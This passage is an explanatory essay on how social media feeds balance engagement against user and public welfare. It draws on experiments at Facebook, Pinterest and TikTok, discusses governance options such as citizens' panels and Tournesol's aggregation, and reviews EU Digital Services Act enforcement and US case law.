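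Removing toxic posts may conflict with commercial aims. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide such posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the sites, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their activity to other social media. Their own posts also became less toxic. In a later account of the experiment, *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) puts the fall in time spent on Facebook at about 10%. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity can hold people's attention while making them worse off, although the results on welfare were mixed.

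The toxicity experiment lasted six weeks, which is too short to show whether its loss would have persisted. YouTube recorded its loss after three weeks and recovered after about twelve. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran for longer than the toxicity experiment, time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so the effect on time spent probably depends on the platform as well as on how it treats hostile posts.

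### Tuning for people who come back

A company can't wait two years after every change to see which users have stayed. Instead, companies usually look for something people do today that predicts whether they will return, then rank items higher if they are likely to prompt it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done at Pinterest, where people collect images.

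The researchers began with people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them then used it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour that came just before this change. Clicking a lot and skimming many topics seemed to be good signs, but were bad ones once they allowed for how much each person was browsing. Saving images and exploring chains of related ones remained good signs.

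Pinterest trained its ranking model to predict the useful kinds of behaviour and added the predictions to its weighted sum. An automatic search proposes the weights, and the team chooses ones that raise measures of retention, under the constraint that immediate engagement holds steady. Rewarding images that led to more downloads and screenshots later in a session raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

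The team also tried penalising images that people were likely to open and abandon within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. An average over all users would have hidden this decline, since heavy users produce most of the activity. For less active users, a glance of more than half a second often led to something useful, so the penalty was removing images they might have valued. The team cut the threshold to half a second. In a month-long test, time spent rose by 0.35%, people hid and reported fewer images, and the trend in active users was positive among both heavy and light users.

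The method can also increase variety with less loss of engagement. Jiang and colleagues, also at Pinterest, report that earlier attempts to diversify recommendations had cut clicks and saves by more than 1%. Wang and colleagues instead doubled the training weight of images that a person had engaged with even though they were unlike the person's usual interests. Saves rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users who pursued at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The earlier loss evidently came from how Pinterest had pursued diversity rather than from diversity itself.

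All this still aims at retention, which is a commercial goal as well as a rough sign of value to users. Part of the argument for these rewards is that deeper actions correlate with longer sessions, and longer sessions with quicker returns, but a habit-forming feed could produce the same correlations. The tests also lasted about a month, and at that point Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms still looked more active than everyone else.

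### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around a measure that was supposed to serve users, society and the company together. It had already begun to show fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) announced that its changes had cut time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. WGBH (2018) reported that this was about 5% of the total and that the number of daily users had still risen slightly worldwide. Nieman Lab noted that daily users fell in North America for the first time.

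In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, because research suggested that passive viewing was bad for well-being. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

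Facebook measured success in points, with one for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, adjusted for how well the people knew each other. Comments could earn the same points whether they were part of a friendly conversation or an argument. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all of these had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before adjustments.

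The change mostly worked commercially. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users generally improved.

Users gained much less, although they found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Many told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse. Zuckerberg had presented well-being as the purpose of the change, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group.

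The damage to public debate was harder to measure, since it came partly from people adapting to the new rules. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, but several in different countries described the same incentive. A holdout experiment on readers would have missed the effect on what parties posted, because both groups of readers see posts by the same politicians.

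One of several remedies Facebook's staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that the system expected people to pass along in long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health topics in spring 2020. When staff wanted to extend it, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", using the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions. Under this condition, Facebook could extend the change to reduce misinformation only if doing so did not materially reduce engagement.

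*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook could rerank a post that its software judged harmful by halving its score. This did not work for the highest-scoring posts, because the formula had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Facebook weighted an "angry" reaction as equal to five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxicity. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't change.

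So for this one weight, Facebook had put up with a harm for three years to avoid a loss that never appeared. Other fixes might still have caused losses, because removing the angry reactions changed the formula only slightly. People clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so at one and a half points each, the angry reactions were worth only about 1% as much as the likes. Comments carried far more weight, and reviving them was one of the main reasons for the 2018 overhaul.

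### Conflicts that remain in the long run

Optimising for the long term aligns a company's interests with its users' only if bad treatment eventually drives users away. Clickbait seems to do this. Other harms may never lead to lost users, because the people affected don't notice them, put up with them or never used the service.

Advertising is the most obvious example of this trade-off. In a recent experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev studied 1,825 American Facebook users, who saw about one advertisement for every eight posts and comments. His browser extension hid most of the advertisements from some of them. These users spent only 5% more time on Facebook, and the effect on their overall engagement was stable over 19 weeks.

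Time spent thus fell by less than 1% for each 10% increase in advertising. If that held above the current level, a company that showed 10% more advertisements per post would show people about 9% more in total. Even in the long run, it has little commercial reason to show fewer. Adding advertisements must stop being profitable at some point, since Facebook doesn't fill the whole feed with them, but an experiment that removes advertisements can't show where.

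The burden may also fall unevenly. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev's model, the most profitable amount of advertising is lower for people who would respond by leaving. Someone who finds it hard to stop using a feed would therefore get more advertisements than someone who can stop easily. About two-thirds of the daily variation in advertising on Facebook was between people, which shows that the company treats them differently, but not why.

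For the average user, however, the harm seems modest. Facebook has kept a random group of users' feeds largely free of advertisements for nine years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered people in this group and ordinary users money to give up Facebook, and found no significant difference in how much they valued it. According to the 2024 version, the typical value was $31.95 a month, and the study could have detected a difference of $3.18. More than half of the researchers worked at Meta, and the group still saw some advertisements. But the result fits Beknazar-Yuzbashev's finding that people barely change their behaviour when advertisements disappear.

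When Beknazar-Yuzbashev replaced users' targeted advertisements with ones meant for other people, the users eventually spent 13% less time on Facebook. Users and Facebook may therefore both prefer relevant advertisements to irrelevant ones, even though they disagree about how many there should be.

Paid placement can do more harm because users can't see what they have missed. Suppose a guest has a 10% chance of booking one hotel, which pays the site £12 per booking, and an 8% chance of booking a slightly less suitable one, which pays £20. The site expects to earn £1.20 from recommending the first hotel and £1.60 from recommending the second. Jannach and Zanker warn that a site that neglects its guests may lose revenue in the short term and credibility in the longer term. That risk should prevent terrible recommendations, but a guest who is fairly happy with the second hotel will come back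 without learning about the first.

A service that makes some of its own content has a similar incentive. Suppose a music subscription service pays 0.4p each time someone plays an outside artist's track and 0.1p for a track it commissioned itself. If it moves 100 of each subscriber's monthly plays to its own tracks, it saves 30p per subscriber, or £3 million a month across ten million subscribers. Subscribers pay the same fee either way, so the service keeps the saving as long as the cheaper tracks are good enough that few people cancel. Outside artists lose income, and listeners get music they like a little less.

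The evidence on both practices is poor. Jannach and Zanker note that a business can use a recommender to steer customers towards profitable items, but they knew of no published research on companies that deliberately bias recommendations. Admitting to it would damage customers' trust. Advertising is easier to study because outsiders can count the advertisements, but they can't tell whether a hotel ranks third because guests like it or because of the commission it pays.

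The last group of harms affects people outside the service. A Polish voter who has never used Facebook still has to choose between parties that have become more negative. She can't cancel an account or spend less time on the site, so even a company that plans decades ahead has no commercial reason to consider her interests, unless the harm leads to new laws or drives advertisers away.

A company that shows users less toxic content might lose some of them to its competitors. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million social media users in India, some of whom saw less toxic content than their usual algorithm would have shown them. The users who had been most drawn to such content became less active and were more likely to look for it on other platforms, so part of the toxicity moved elsewhere.

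## Who should set the balance between commercial, public and personal aims?

Giving Facebook's users better controls, or estimating more accurately what they want, would not help a Polish voter who has never used the site. The argument that satisfying each user is not enough has four steps.

1. A feed affects people other than its user. Someone whose feed makes them more hostile to the other party also votes, argues and posts.
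2. Users mostly leave these effects out of their choices. One person's feed makes almost no difference to the general level of hostility, and Lazar and colleagues point out that no click expresses support for democratic deliberation.
3. A feed can therefore suit every user and still leave them all worse off.
4. So someone has to weigh these effects in some way other than by adding up individual choices.

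Suppose each of a network's 1,000 users can have an angry feed or a calm one. The angry feed gives its user 3 more units of benefit but takes 0.01 units from each of the other 999 people. Anyone who switches to the calm feed alone loses 3 units and gains nothing, because the other feeds stay angry. If everyone switches, each person loses 3 units but gains 9.99. A company that asked each user about their own feed would still show everyone the angry one, even if all the answers were honest.

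The conclusion depends on the size of the harm. If each angry feed harmed other people by 0.002 instead of 0.01, the reduction in harm from everyone switching would be worth only about 2 to each person, and they would be better off keeping their angry feeds. Nobody has measured this harm for a real feed. The argument shows that individual choices can't settle everything, but it doesn't establish who should decide.

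### People who would pay for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use a platform willingly and still wish it didn't exist. In 2023 the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university deactivate, including themselves. The students had reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might act on their answers.

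| Current users' answers, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The researchers explain the reversal by comparing two measures of value. Let u(1) be the value of using a platform that others use, and u(0) the value of staying off it while others use it. Life without the platform counts as zero. For a free platform:

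value of having an account = u(1) − u(0)

value of the platform's existence = u(1)

Someone is in a "product market trap" if they would lose by leaving a platform alone but would be better off if it didn't exist. For the average user, TikTok's existence is a loss of $24 even though using it is worth $55 when everyone else does, so being the only person to stay away would mean a loss of $79. Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. When researchers ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook, they measure only the loss from leaving alone.

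Some of the students might have disliked technology companies or misunderstood an unusual question. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, and found that students put a large positive value on the apps' existence. But the figures depend on the question. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 60% in the table. For Instagram, the figure was 57%, compared with 46% in the table. Students also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening.

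The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), accepts that college students don't represent all users and that older adults may fear missing out less. It suggests that regulators change default notification settings and look at notifications and recommendations that play on this fear. Some of the researchers have founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. The experiment compared having a platform with not having it, so it can't show that a different ranking would free anyone from the trap. But it weakens the claim that people must benefit from a service because they keep using it.

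### Leaving it to companies or their users

The case for letting companies decide rests on consumer sovereignty, the idea that firms should answer to what people choose. A company can test a change on millions of people, and it loses customers if it gets the balance wrong. It also has a claim to free expression, since it chooses what to put first, as a newspaper editor does.

Critics object that this gives a few firms power over public debate without making them answer to the public. *Algorithms and democracy* (2026), a study for the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra, describes platforms as "private governors of public conversations". Even a well-meaning company may lose sight of what people value. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" inside the company, then "ad impressions" for advertisers and "quarterly revenue" for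 investors.

Defenders reply that it is easier to leave a bad app than to escape a bad law. That is a good answer for a service people use alone, such as a film catalogue. It is much weaker for the students who would pay to be rid of TikTok but would lose out if only they left, and it doesn't apply to the Polish voter, who was never a customer.

Letting individual users set the balance would avoid both corporate and government control. Under an arrangement called middleware, people could choose among ranking services from outside suppliers, so two neighbours with opposite politics could each have the feed they wanted. Lazar and colleagues report that middleware has largely stalled because platforms, citing competition and data protection law, won't share the behavioural data these services need.

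Users' choices would still not account for effects on other people. A supporter of user control could answer that people become more public-spirited when they set rules for a feed than when they scroll through it. *Alexandria* (2025), a study that let people turn values up or down in their feeds, offers mixed support. Participants often turned up "knowledge, informativeness" (72.3%), but they turned down "collectivism" as often as spam and bots (both 43.2%). Users might well promote informative posts unprompted, but these results give little reason to expect them to promote the common good in general.

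### Editors and legislators

Editors and other experts can check facts and judge sources in ways that few users have time for, and a broadcaster's editors have a duty under its charter to consider people who rarely watch. But giving experts control invites the charge of paternalism, and the public didn't choose them and may not share their priorities. Readers can compare one editor's choices with those of other outlets, but if one team of experts set the ranking for a billion users, those users would have no rival ranking to compare. Experts are also better qualified to judge whether a post is accurate than to decide how much enjoyment users should give up for accuracy.

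An elected legislature answers to everyone, including people who don't use the service, and it can set rules for all companies at once. In the Indian experiment described in the previous section, the users most drawn to toxic content looked for it elsewhere when their feeds showed less of it. A rule for every platform would leave them fewer places to find it, and no company would lose customers by acting before its competitors.

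The danger is that a government with the power to order feeds to promote "social cohesion" could use it to suppress opponents it calls divisive. Elections are a weak protection if the government can influence what voters read before them. The best reply is to limit the law to procedure. Companies would have to publish their criteria, offer alternatives and let outsiders test the results, but the government would have no say over which opinions rank highly. Such a law may change little, however, because a company can disclose how it maximises engagement and continue to do so.

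### Asking a panel of citizens

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems. The organisers choose members by lottery, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Members don't need to win re-election or sell advertisements, and some may never have used the platform. The Tyee (2026) describes a Canadian assembly of 42 people, from every province and territory, who spent more than 40 hours discussing false information and harmful speech online. They agreed on 43 recommendations and concluded that social media companies owed their users a duty of care. They wanted a federal Digital Safety Commission to oversee the companies.

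Few people take part when everyone is allowed to vote, although this sounds more democratic. When Facebook held a vote on its policies in 2012, about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, less than 0.1%. The result would have been binding only if 30% had voted. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the last platform referendum "a useless failure" and recommends assemblies instead.

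*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "daily algorithm ballot", in which users would vote on temporary priorities such as boosting local news. If turnout matched that of Facebook's user vote, about 7,000 people would vote on a network of ten million, so a campaign group with 4,000 loyal members could win every day.

A panel doesn't need a high turnout, but it is small. If organisers picked 42 people purely at random, a group that made up 5% of the population would have no member on the panel about 12% of the time. Organisers can reserve places to prevent this. People willing to give up 40 hours may also differ from those who decline, which is harder to correct for.

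Panels also depend on others to act on their recommendations. Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) ran three online pilot assemblies on misleading climate content, and Meta later announced a global Community Forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. BIT was encouraged by the pilots, though it was assessing its own project. It suggested that Meta could refine and test the options the assemblies had shortlisted, which left the decision with Meta. A panel would have real authority only if the company or legislature committed beforehand to adopt the panel's recommendations, or at least to explain publicly why it rejected them.

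### Turning many opinions into one rule

A panel that agreed on a goal would still have to choose a numerical weight for it. In earlier sections, posts X and Y had engagement scores of 0.20 and 0.34, and Y expressed five of the eight threats to democracy. The company subtracts a penalty from a post's score for each threat it expresses, and any penalty above 0.028 puts X first. Suppose five panel members propose penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.

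| | Average penalty | Median penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 0.026 (Y first) | 0.03 (X first) |
| The member who wants 0.05 says 1 | 0.216 (X first) | 0.03 (X first) |

If a group sets the balance by averaging its members' proposals, one member can control the result by exaggerating. Using the median, or middle proposal, removes the incentive to exaggerate. As long as everyone prefers a result closer to what they actually want, nobody can do better than answer honestly. However, the median ignores how strongly people feel.

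Tournesol, a non-profit website that recommends YouTube videos, uses a more elaborate version of this idea. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which the site has used since September 2023. Contributors compare two videos at a time and say which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. Software turns each person's comparisons into scores, puts everyone's scores on a common scale and combines them. Like the median, the combining rule limits how far any one person can move the result.

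An open website also has to deal with fake accounts. Tournesol fully trusts people with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those of the World Health Organization, and these people can vouch for others. Accounts without such backing still get a small vote. For each video, the extra voting power that Tournesol gives to accounts beyond what their trust would justify can't exceed

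2 + 0.1 × total trust of the people who rated the video

Suppose ten fully trusted people and 50 unknown accounts publicly rate a video. The unknown accounts are limited to a combined 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes, so each gets 0.06 of a vote. If an attacker creates 450 more accounts, each of the 500 gets 0.006, and together they still have 3 votes against the trusted users' 10. Ratings that people keep private count for half, since outsiders can't audit them.

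By September 2024, more than 10,000 Tournesol users had made 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos. According to *Tournesol* (2021), the community judges the videos, and visitors can adjust how much each quality criterion counts in their own recommendations. This division of labour is useful, but Tournesol's contributors are volunteers, not a cross-section of the public, and its list of trusted email addresses favours people who belong to institutions. Tournesol shows that collective scoring can work on a live service, but it does not show that this leaves viewers or society better off.

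### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, divides authority over feeds between companies, users and regulators.

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and let users switch easily between any options on offer |
| 34 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess systemic risks from their design and algorithms at least once a year |
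| 35 | The same large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | The same large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |

Under Article 27, a company must name its most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't have to publish the weights. Moehring and colleagues want policymakers to require companies to disclose the weights, along with the internal measures they use to judge the teams that build the feed. Those measures would show what a company rewards its engineers for, even if its public explanation differs.

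The risks in Article 34 include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and mental well-being. Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the possible remedies. The company makes the first assessment and chooses the remedy, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can reject both and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The law comes closest to setting the balance itself here, because someone has to decide how much harm to public debate is too much.

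Article 38 gives users an alternative to profiling but lets the company keep profiling as the default. The alternative doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most popular posts in the country would qualify if everyone saw the same list.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, tested the rules on user choice in court. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the apps returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The group first complained to the Irish regulator that supervises Meta. Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reports that the group went to court because it saw no progress there.

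On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that moving between sections of an app is not "a deliberate choice" to go back to profiling. Making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue", and the court held that this also violated Article 25, which bans manipulative design. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

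Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October 2025, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. An appeal court then suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, ten weeks after the election that had made the case urgent. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) of 10 March upheld the order and doubled the limit on the penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million. It had also complained that the small arrow leading to Instagram's other feeds was too obscure, but the court rejected this on the grounds that people know what a drop-down menu looks like.

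The case hasn't yet settled what the law means. It began as a request for urgent, provisional measures, and Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. It argues that the Commission and European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. Fabbri notes that the Commission hasn't officially interpreted how platforms should meet Article 27's requirement on user choice, so in practice only Dutch users have had a right that the law also gives other Europeans.

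Fabbri also asks whether people will use the option. In August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to help find out how often people switch to feeds without profiling or use other controls. Even if few do, the ruling means that those who have made a choice don't have to make it again every day.

### The Commission and addictive feeds

The Commission has been more active on systemic risks. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok's parent company had hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

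In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. According to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026), Meta has to change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros. Fabbri quotes the Commission's objection that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as "highly personalised recommendations" contribute to compulsive use.

A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, concerned the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and says it can harm mental health, especially among children and vulnerable adults. It faults both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its response.

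In its November finding, the Commission treats revealed preference as a possible source of harm. If it confirms this view, a company won't be able to defend such a feed just by showing that users kept watching. But all three findings are preliminary, and companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

These cases mostly concern harm to users, which is easier to show than harm to elections or public debate. They also carry less risk of political manipulation. A regulator can limit endless videos about sadness without choosing between political parties, which it might have to do if it judged a feed's effect on "civic discourse".

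### Prominence for public service media

Lawmakers can also require services to make certain content easy to find. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows but doesn't require member states to ensure "appropriate prominence" for services of general interest. Britain's Media Act 2024 provides for rules that make public broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer, prominent on smart televisions and similar devices.

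These rules cover the menu on the television, not the order of videos on YouTube. In July 2025 Ofcom, the British media regulator, said that public service programmes should be prominent on YouTube too, and that there was a strong case for legislation. Such a law would help broadcasters reach people who never open their apps. It would also let the state favour particular speakers, which is tolerable only if those speakers are independent of the government. A government that controlled its national broadcaster could use the same law to put propaganda at the top of people's feeds.

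### Feeds and free speech in the United States

American lawmakers have less room to act because the First Amendment protects private speech, which can include a company's choices about what to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and rank posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts for fuller analysis. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state can't override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views.

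The majority expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the company's own standards. A company that demotes hostile posts because it disapproves of them has a strong claim to protection, but one that simply predicts clicks may, oddly, have a weaker one. A law requiring a bridging algorithm would probably face a serious challenge, although a company could adopt one voluntarily.

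Treating a feed as the company's speech can also make the company liable for it. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting the "blackout challenge" shown in a video TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't cover the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court rejected a similar attempt to hold Facebook responsible for its algorithm.

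Most new American rules concern children. By late 2025 nine states had passed bills regulating social media for minors, according to a policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues. A federal bill, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would bar platforms from personalising recommendations for anyone under 17, but Congress was still considering it in June 2026. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The court said whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on how its algorithm works.
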